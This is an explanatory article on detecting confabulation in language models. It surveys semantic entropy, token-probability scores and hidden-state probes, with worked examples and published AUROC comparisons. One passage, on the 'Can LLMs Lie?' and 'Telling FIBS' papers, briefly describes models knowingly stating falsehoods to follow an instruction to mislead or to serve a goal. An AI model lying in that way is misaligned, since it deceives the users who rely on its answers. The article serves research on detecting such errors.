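# Detecting confabulation from a language model's internal signals

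## What confabulation is and where a detector can look for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It sometimes presents false or unsupported claims as fact, in the same fluent, assured style as true ones. Researchers call these claims hallucinations. Confabulations are hallucinations that arise when the model lacks the relevant fact or cannot retrieve it. Detection methods try to flag these claims before a reader relies on them. Some inspect only the finished text, while others use signals from the model itself, such as how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, or the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

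In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001.

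Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that contradict the outside world, such as an invented title, from errors that contradict the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 made the second kind when it counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK, which has one. Confabulation research mostly concerns the first kind.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. At every layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation. It uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through the layers is called a pass.

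The model usually picks each token by a random draw, and the sampling temperature sets how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, while lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. If a model gives "Boosting" a 60% chance of starting the title and "Efficient" 40%, lowering the temperature to 0.1 changes the chances to roughly 98% and 2%. The random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of draws, then determines which title comes out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used temperature 0.1 to get the model's "best" answer and temperature 1 to see what else it might have answered.

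### Four cases behind a wrong or missing title

The title may not be in the model. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays, and a dissertation title is similar. They derive that, for such facts, the hallucination rate after initial training on a large body of text should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

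The model may also have stored the title but fail to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using only the model's behaviour. To test storage, they gave a model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the name that completes a fact, and had it either continue the passage or answer a question placed at the end. If more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right, the fact counted as encoded. For the fact to count as known, the model had to answer four separate questions about it correctly without the passage. Two of these reversed the fact, as if asking for a dissertation's author rather than an author's dissertation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them unless they first wrote out intermediate reasoning. The facts all came from Wikipedia,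 which developers have good reason to favour in training, so storage may well be less complete for facts about an obscure thesis.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested retrieval by giving the model the first token of the correct answer as a hint and letting it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. But the hint also narrows the possible answers. The first token of Kalai's real title, for example, rules out most false ones, and a good guesser might then complete it without having stored it. Sok and colleagues therefore call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" and treat whether the model had stored the answer as a separate question.

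A false title could also be a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts a false answer as a lie only if the model knows the true answer and is following an instruction to mislead or pursuing a goal that lying serves, such as selling a product by any means. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves out intent and defines "knowing falsehoods" as statements that the model believes to be false. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes anything, so it uses proxies for belief. Under one of its proxies, a model believes a statement if it predicts some body of training text well and could not have done so without internalizing that the statement is true. The plain question about Kalai's thesis gave the chatbots no reason to mislead, so a lie is the least likely explanation for their false titles.

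Finally, the model may express uncertainty, with "I don't know" or "I am not sure, but maybe". None of the three chatbots did this, and DeepSeek-V3 didn't either when Kalai and colleagues asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

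An honest "I don't know" is visible in the text. The other three cases (a missing fact, a failed retrieval and a lie) can all produce the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell them apart from that sentence alone. This is the main reason to look beyond the text.

### Two definitions that sort errors differently

"Confabulation" comes from clinical psychology, where it describes patients, often with brain damage, who fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. Language model researchers measure it using two incompatible definitions.

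Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one, under identical instructions. They exclude lies told in pursuit of a reward, systematic failures of reasoning, and answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception.

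Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's errors by whether they persist. They take a question that the model got wrong and ask it again under many conditions, varying the instructions, the sampling settings and the wording (without adding hints). If the model answers correctly under any condition, they call the error a "semantic illusion". (The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know it was Noah.) If the model never answers correctly but admits doubt at least once, they label the error expressed uncertainty. They call an error a confabulation only if the model stays wrong and confident under every condition.

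For a model whose first answer to the dissertation question is false, the two schemes compare as follows.

| What the model does when asked again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a new false title each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the right title on some draws | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Repeats one false title under every wording | Consistent error, outside the term | Confabulation |
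| Repeats one false title, but gives the right one under some paraphrase | Outside the term, since only the seed varies in their test | Semantic illusion |
| Gives varying false titles, and "I don't know" under some paraphrase | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

The two definitions agree fully only in the top row. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sotorasib error as their main example of confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would class it as a semantic illusion, because they count a change of sampling as one of the test conditions. A false title that never varies is a clear confabulation under the newer definition, but the older one excludes it. A claim that a method "detects confabulations" therefore means little unless we know which definition it uses.

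Neither definition directly identifies the cause of an error. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they define to a lack of knowledge, and Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, likewise say that a model's answers disagree because it lacks sufficient knowledge. But a model that names the right protein in some samples clearly has some knowledge of the fact. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the persistence test is also limited, because testing more conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The confabulation rate is therefore only an upper bound on how often the model cannot reach the answer.

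A model can also get the label that signals accessible knowledge by luck. Kim and colleagues' full grid of 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings has 450 conditions. A model that guessed a birthday uniformly at random in each would be right at least once about 71% of the time. Real models do not guess uniformly, and none would guess a dissertation title by chance, but the problem seems serious for questions with few possible answers. The lighter protocol that Kim and colleagues recommend, about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness, cuts the same chance to around 3%. The choice of instructions matters at least as much. When they added one that invited "I don't know", the share of errors labelled as confabulation fell from 36% to 4%.

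### Four places to look, and who can look there

A detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer scores above a random right one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated detector rates answers 80% likely to be wrong, about 80% of them are wrong. A detector that assigned 51% to every wrong answer and 50% to every right one would have a perfect AUROC, but its scores would be useless as probabilities. The "wrong" answers in these tests usually include every kind of error, so a published AUROC rarely measures how well a detector finds confabulation alone.

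The finished text is the easiest place for a detector to look. A text filter needs only the output, so anyone can run one on any model, open or closed. In the dissertation case, searching a library catalogue would show whether the model's answer was right.

Collecting a set of sampled answers takes more queries. The user puts the question to the same model several times (ten, in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues) and checks whether the titles agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, and it works on a closed model as long as the provider leaves some randomness in the answers. Providers have been removing the temperature setting, which lets users control the amount of randomness. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still took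 a temperature setting, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the setting as removed in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* and reports the same for Claude Opus 4.7. Users can still repeat the question to such models, but they can't request a low-temperature "best" answer or control how widely the other answers vary.

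Token probabilities show the alternatives without resampling. If a model gives similar probabilities to "Boosting", "Algebraic" and "Efficient" as the opening of the title, the spread is visible at the first token. Sok and colleagues measured that spread as entropy, which is high when many options have similar probabilities. It predicted errors in all 16 of their models, with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. However, entropy can also be high when only the wording is uncertain. A model that would give the same title every time can still split its probability between opening the answer with "The" and with "Kalai's".

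Providers decide whether to expose these probabilities. GPT-4 did not expose them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they could not compute the standard version of their measure for it. For OpenAI's later models, the evidence again comes from users. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support them, though one poster still got some from GPT-5.1. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

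The deepest place a detector can look is the model's hidden states, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. To build one for invented titles, a researcher would collect questions with known answers, record the hidden state as the model answers each, label the answers right or wrong, and fit the probe to those labels. Farquhar and colleagues did this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, to compare with their own method. Building a probe requires the model's weights, or at least a provider that will share activations. Anyone with the hardware can build one for an open-weight model such as Llama, but for a closed model only the developer and anyone it gives access can. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues defined storage and recall by behaviour, and outsiders' evidence about probes comes from open models, which are generally not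 the strongest ones.

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, is computed from a model's outputs, though it often appears in discussions of what a model "knows internally". The method samples answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and a discrete version counts them. Neither uses hidden states, so two models with different activations but the same distribution over answers would get the same score. Semantic entropy is "internal" only in the sense that it estimates this distribution, which no single answer reveals.

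## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement among sampled answers

If someone asks a chatbot ten times for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it may give ten different titles or one title phrased ten ways. Only the first result suggests that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy is designed to distinguish the two cases. The standard account is Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 study in *Nature*, which extended a 2023 paper by Lorenz Kuhn and two of the same authors.

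### From ten answers to one number

The calculation starts with N sampled answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, and kept out very unlikely tokens by sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens and only within the smallest set that held 90% of the probability. They also generated a separate "best" answer at low temperature, graded only that answer as right or wrong, and used the spread of the ten samples to predict the grade.

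The next step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The question counts as part of each answer. "Paris" alone makes no claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges entailment. The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

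Finally, one estimates the probability p(C) of each group C and computes the entropy:

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

The sum runs over all groups. H is in nats when the logarithm is natural. H is zero when every answer falls in one group and grows as the answers spread more evenly over more groups.

There are two ways to estimate p(C). The likelihood-weighted version multiplies an answer's token probabilities to get its probability, adds these up within each group, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because they have more tokens. To offset this, Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, though they admit this has little theoretical justification. The discrete version divides the number of answers in the group by N, the number of samples. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) prints the divisor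 as K, the number of groups, but this must be a slip, because the text describes p(C) as the fraction of answers in the group. For groups of seven, two and one, dividing by K would give 2.33, 0.67 and 0.33, which sum to more than 1.

Suppose seven of the ten answers give one dissertation title, two give another, and one gives a third. The discrete version yields

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

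With ten samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all the titles are identical, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, when they are all different. The calculation doesn't compare answers with the facts, so it can't detect errors that the model repeats consistently.

The two versions of semantic entropy, counting answers and weighting them by likelihood, can disagree widely on the same answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" ten times. It named Saudi Arabia five times, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. Counting gives 1.50 nats. The paper's likelihood weighting gives 0.52 nats, printed as 0.22 because the paper uses base-10 logarithms. Part of the gap arises because the paper's method adds the probability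 of "Saudi Arabia" once for each of its five appearances, which counts the answer's popularity twice. Adding the probability of each distinct answer only once gives 1.24 nats.

The oil question also shows that high entropy does not always mean error. Kuwait is arguably as good an answer as Saudi Arabia, and a model with the relevant facts could alternate between the two. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate disagreement caused by the question from disagreement caused by the model's lack of information.

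### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from five datasets, with 400 test questions from each:

- TriviaQA (trivia)
- SQuAD (general knowledge)
- BioASQ (life sciences)
- NQ-Open (real Google queries)
- SVAMP (elementary maths word problems)

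Some of these datasets come with passages that contain the answer. The researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The models answered in one sentence, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer matched the reference answer.

They compared semantic entropy with three other scores. Naive entropy uses the same kind of samples but skips the grouping. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether its best answer is true. The prompt also includes up to 20 solved examples. Embedding regression is the logistic-regression probe from the previous section.

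Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for embedding regression. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. The comparison with naive entropy seems the most informative because it isolates the effect of grouping answers by meaning, which raised the AUROC by about 0.10. Embedding regression did worse still when Farquhar and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

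Farquhar and colleagues call these AUROCs a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the wrong answers include consistent errors. They also argue that confabulations must be a main kind of error, because a probe can in principle learn to detect other kinds, yet it performed worse than semantic entropy. This inference is weak, since the probe may have performed worse only because it was a simple classifier trained on a few hundred questions.

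A system can use the score to decide which questions to decline. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and it refuses the 20 with the highest entropy. If 16 of those answers would have been wrong, the model withholds four correct answers, but it gets 56 of the remaining 80 right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Farquhar and colleagues summarize this trade-off by plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered and taking the area under the curve. Semantic entropy also had a larger area than the other scores, on average over the five datasets. The area depends partly on the model's initial accuracy, so it is less useful than AUROC for comparing different models.

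### Breaking a long text into claims

A biography makes many claims, so two biographies of the same person rarely agree or disagree on everything. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next, which shows uncertainty about what to mention rather than about the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each claim into questions. A language model splits the text into factual claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that it might answer. The original model then answers every question three times, given the text that came before the claim. The researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, and average it over the six questions. They also loosen the grouping rule so that two answers match if at least one entails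 the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum, so expressed uncertainty counts as evidence against the claim.

The researchers tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy did better overall than a version of P(True) and than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true. But when the researchers rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest. With only 45 false claims, such small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. The researchers say the main source of errors is the question-writing step, which sometimes produces questions that miss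 the obvious point of a claim.

Checking a long text this way requires many extra answers. Each claim needs eighteen new answers, so even a short biography with about seven claims needs roughly 130.

### Cost, grouping and temperature

Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy increases the computation for a single question by five to ten times. The entailment checks add to this. The algorithm makes nine comparisons for ten identical answers and 45 for ten different ones, and each comparison can take two entailment judgments. The method therefore needs the most computation when the answers vary most, and those are the questions that most need checking.

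The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure on a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know, which the entailment model has no information about.

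Li and Du point out that grouping can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the judge accepts that A matches B and that B matches C, but not that A matches C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new group, so the entropy is 0.64 nats. If B comes first, A and C both join it and the entropy is zero.

Li and Du replace the hard groups with partial memberships, so that one answer can belong partly to several meanings. They combine entailment scores with a measure of how close two sentences are in topic and wording, and compute an entropy from the resulting similarities. In their tests with Llama 3.2 1B, partial membership beat hard assignment on all four datasets. Using only similarity of topic and wording reduced performance the most, because two answers can be on the same subject and still contradict each other. The method still needs several samples per question. It did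 poorly with three answers, and its performance levelled off at around ten.

Changing the sampling temperature changes the entropy being measured. For the model that was split 60/40 between two titles, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 cuts the entropy from 0.67 nats to 0.09, so ten samples would all agree about 84% of the time. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore not valid at another, and at very low temperatures many questions on which the model is uncertain would score zero, the same as those on which it is certain. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but this is unlikely to hold for large changes in temperature. The providers that have fixed the temperature at 1 use the same value as these studies.

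### Ten samples are few

Suppose a model gives one title with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33 nats. Ten samples will miss the second title 35% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. Counting assigns no probability to a meaning that never came up, so on average it underestimates the entropy. The estimate from ten samples also can't exceed 2.30 nats, whether a question has ten equally likely answers or a thousand.

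McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the shortfall on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used likelihood-weighted entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. On BioASQ, the mean squared error of the ten-sample count ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across models. In some cases the error was small, such as 0.09 for Gemma 3 on the HotpotQA dataset, leaving little to correct.

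Their correction comes from ecology, where a researcher who has caught ten animals wants to know how many species the catch missed. A standard rule estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species as the share of animals caught so far that are the only one of their species. For the 7/2/1 split of titles, this is one in ten. An existing estimator scales down the observed probabilities accordingly and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of ten could easily have missed, which raises the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.00 nats. The rule fails if all ten titles differ, because it then puts the chance of another new title at 100%. McCabe and colleagues address this by adding a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. On BioASQ, the modified version cut the error to between 0.69 and 0.83.

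In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) extend the same idea by solving for a missing share consistent with the observed counts. In simulations with ten samples and more than ten categories, their estimator had the lowest average error for every type of distribution they tested.

A more accurate entropy estimate may not detect errors much better, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If counting sampled answers lowers every score by a similar amount, the order stays the same. McCabe and colleagues ranked methods by how well they flagged wrong answers. Two estimates of the number of distinct meanings, which don't measure how evenly the answers are spread across those meanings, beat all but one of the other methods that need only text. A variant of McCabe and Huang's own estimator came third in that ranking, behind one other entropy-based method. Most of the useful signal may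 be whether the sampled answers have one meaning or several.

### Getting by with fewer answers

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) use a Bayesian method to estimate semantic entropy. They start with a belief about how a model might distribute its answers over meanings, update it with each sample, and report the entropy they expect under the updated belief. Because the belief covers meanings that haven't appeared yet, the estimate isn't automatically zero when two answers are identical. They use 200 other questions to estimate how many meanings to expect.

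Token probabilities also set a lower bound on the probability of a meaning. If the model gives one wording a probability of 0.58, the meaning it expresses must have a probability of at least 0.58, however rarely that meaning appears in the sample. Even a single answer can therefore be informative, because if its probability is close to 1, almost no probability is left for other meanings and the entropy must be near zero.

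They compared this estimator with the earlier ones on three models and four of the datasets from the *Nature* study. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | P(True) | Counting, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Counting, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.436 | 0.670 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.647 | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.691 |

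The advantage is largest with two samples and almost disappears for Mistral with five. The estimator can also use more samples where they are needed, drawing answers until the uncertainty about the entropy, measured as variance, falls below a chosen level. (The paper prints this inequality backwards, contradicting its own explanation.) On average, Ciosek and colleagues matched the earlier method's AUROC with 59% of the samples, or about six answers instead of ten.

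P(True) deserves more attention than its average in the *Nature* study suggests. On Llama 2 7B, it did worse than guessing on all four datasets. On the larger and newer Mistral model, it scored 0.843 on SVAMP, and on NQ-Open it beat the Bayesian estimator, 0.731 to 0.705, when the estimator used two samples per question. With five samples, the Bayesian estimator was ahead again. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. None of these comparisons includes a model near the current frontier, so it's hard to say whether sampling would still do better there.

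### How stable is the score?

A model's probabilities are somewhat arbitrary. For example, storing the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory shifts the probabilities slightly. Vipulanandan and colleagues therefore estimate how sensitive each answer's probability is to a small disturbance, using mathematical tools from quantum mechanics rather than rewording the question or running the model again. They then adjust the probabilities towards higher entropy, allowing larger adjustments where the probabilities are less stable. They replace H with a related measure, −log Σ p(C)², which gives less weight to rare answers. For the 7/2/1 split, it comes to 0.62 nats.

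In 116 experiments on models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they report that the method matched or outperformed semantic entropy and the other baselines, including on models stored with 8 or 4 bits per weight. Their explanation of why it works is less convincing. In the oil example, they credit the adjustment with lowering the entropy from 0.22 to 0.13 on their base-10 scale, but the two figures come from different formulas. Their own formula gives 0.10 for the unadjusted probabilities, so the adjustment raised the entropy. They also write that the adjustment made Saudi Arabia more probable, but their table shows its probability falling from 0.89 to 0.86.

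More usefully, Vipulanandan and colleagues found that their adjustment barely changed scores near zero but changed scores between 0.25 and 0.75 a lot. If that range uses the same base-10 scale as the oil example, the 7/2/1 split falls just inside it, at 0.27. A cut-off in this range will sort many questions almost arbitrarily, and they recommend consulting another signal for scores that fall there. This evidence is indirect, though, because they measured how much their adjustment changed the scores, not how often decisions based on those scores were wrong.

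The token probabilities of the answers already drawn could serve as that second signal, and using them requires no extra samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines them with semantic entropy on the grounds that the two measures fail on different questions. The combination still has trouble detecting errors that the model makes confidently every time.

Other methods avoid repeated sampling. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) scores a single answer by the model's average and peak uncertainty over its tokens. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the difference in performance between this score and methods that use many samples was not statistically significant. If that holds up, users can avoid much of the computation semantic entropy requires wherever the provider exposes token probabilities. Kossen and colleagues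 also use a single pass, but they train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state.

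## Uncertainty read from activations in a single pass

Sampling ten titles every time someone asks about Kalai's dissertation takes a lot of compute. With a semantic entropy probe, a developer does most of that computation once, while training the probe.

### Building the probe

Kossen and colleagues have the model answer a training question by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). They save the hidden state at one layer and one token. The model then answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and they compute the discrete semantic entropy of those ten answers. They repeat this for 1,000 to 2,000 questions, label each question's entropy as high or low, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved hidden state.

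The regression multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the entropy is high. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers. For their main comparisons, the researchers joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which gives 20,480 inputs, far more than the number of training questions. A probe with that many inputs can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so tests on new data are especially important.

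The threshold between high and low entropy is the one that minimizes the sum of squared differences between each question's entropy and its group's average. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3 nats. Splitting between 0.3 and 1.6 gives a sum of 0.31, while splitting between 1.6 and 1.9 gives 1.83, so the first split is better. Dividing the questions into two equal halves worked almost as well.

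This procedure only requires knowing whether the model's ten titles agree, so it doesn't need the correct answers that training a probe on correctness would. Kossen and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore train probes on huge sets of unlabelled questions, though they did not try this.

The probe also inherits the weakness of its labels. If a model gives the same false title ten times, the question is labelled "low", and the probe learns to treat similar hidden states as safe. *HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations that models produce with high certainty, found such low-entropy errors in Mistral models at temperature 1, and more at 0.5. Labelling at a low temperature would therefore make the probe miss more of these errors.

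### Before the first token and after the last

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and at the last token of the answer, just before the marker that ends it. At the end of short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse at the end of the prompt.

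The signal can exist before any answer does because all ten samples start from the same prompt, and the prompt and the model's weights already determine how likely every possible answer is. Kossen and colleagues found that a simple classifier can recover a summary of that distribution from a few layers' activations at one token. For short answers, part of this summary may just be the spread of probabilities over the first token, which Sok and colleagues used to predict errors. Kossen and colleagues did not include that spread among their baselines, so it's unclear how much more their probe detects.

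An early reading lets a system decline a question, or search for the answer, before it writes anything. However, this reading depends only on the question, so it is the same whichever title the model goes on to write, whereas a reading at the end of the answer can depend on the title.

The probe might also detect the type of question rather than the model's uncertainty. With Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, the AUROC for predicting entropy was very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ is the only one of their datasets with many yes/no questions, which have few possible answers and so tend to have low entropy. A probe that only recognized yes/no questions would therefore predict entropy well on BioASQ.

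To test whether the probe tracks the model's actual uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B the TriviaQA passages that contain the answers. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, from a cluster around 0.9, although it had not been trained on prompts with passages. The questions were the same, so the probe cannot have relied on them alone. But a long passage changes a prompt in many ways, so adding irrelevant passages of the same length would have been a useful control.

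### The 2024 results

Semantic entropy probes predict entropy as a way to predict errors. On data like their training data, they predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes. With Llama 2 7B, the correctness probe did better at most layers on TriviaQA, SQuAD and BioASQ, but not on NQ-Open.

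When Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, the entropy probes did better on average.

| Model | Lead of entropy probes over correctness probes on new tasks (AUROC, ± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.105 ± 0.035 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.099 ± 0.029 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.077 ± 0.013 |
| Llama 2 70B (two answer lengths) | 0.079 ± 0.030 and 0.022 ± 0.004 |
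| Llama 3 70B | 0.062 ± 0.019 |

With Llama 2 7B, the lead was especially large on BioASQ, so BioASQ's yes/no questions may account for some of it. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly still beat both kinds of probe.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the entropy probes' lead over correctness probes. First, entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy grading, so entropy should be easier to read from hidden states. Consistent with this, their probes predicted entropy more accurately than the correctness probes predicted correctness. Second, a correctness probe learns shortcuts. If a model answers questions about sport well and questions about opera badly, the probe can do well on one dataset by detecting the topic, but that shortcut may not help on another.

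### A less favourable comparison

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy probes on newer models in *ICR Probe*, which introduced their own detector. They also tested SAPLMA, a probe trained on correctness, and length-normalized entropy, a score based on the model's output probabilities. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA), with training and test questions from the same dataset.

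| Model | Length-normalized entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe (SAPLMA) | ICR Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The correctness probe beat the entropy probe in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The entropy probe also lost its advantage on new data. When Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the entropy probe's AUROC fell by 11.7% on average, compared with 10.2% for the correctness probe and 8.6% for their own probe.

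Each paper compares a new method with older ones, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own, so neither comparison is neutral. The results also depend on the dataset. With Gemma 2, the entropy probe reached 0.78 on TriviaQA, which both papers used, but only about 0.64 on each of the other three datasets. The claim that entropy is a better training target than correctness therefore looks doubtful for newer models, though training on entropy still has the practical advantage of not needing an answer key.

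### How the hidden state changes between layers

A semantic entropy probe uses the hidden state itself, while the ICR Probe uses how each layer changes it. Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. Self-attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Researchers often describe the feed-forward networks as where a model stores facts. The new hidden state is the old one plus the contributions of both steps.

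Zhang and colleagues want to know which step drives the change. Comparing the sizes of the two contributions could mislead, because the feed-forward network receives the output of attention and may simply amplify it. They compare directions instead:

1. For each token, they average the attention weights over all of the layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and keep the context tokens with the highest weights.
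2. They measure how strongly the change in the hidden state points towards each of those tokens' hidden states, and convert the results into shares that sum to 1.
3. They compare these shares with the attention weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

A low score means that the hidden state moved towards the tokens the layer attended to, so attention probably drove the change. A high score suggests that the feed-forward network drove it. Averaging over tokens gives one score per layer, and a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters, trained on graded answers, turns these scores into a verdict.

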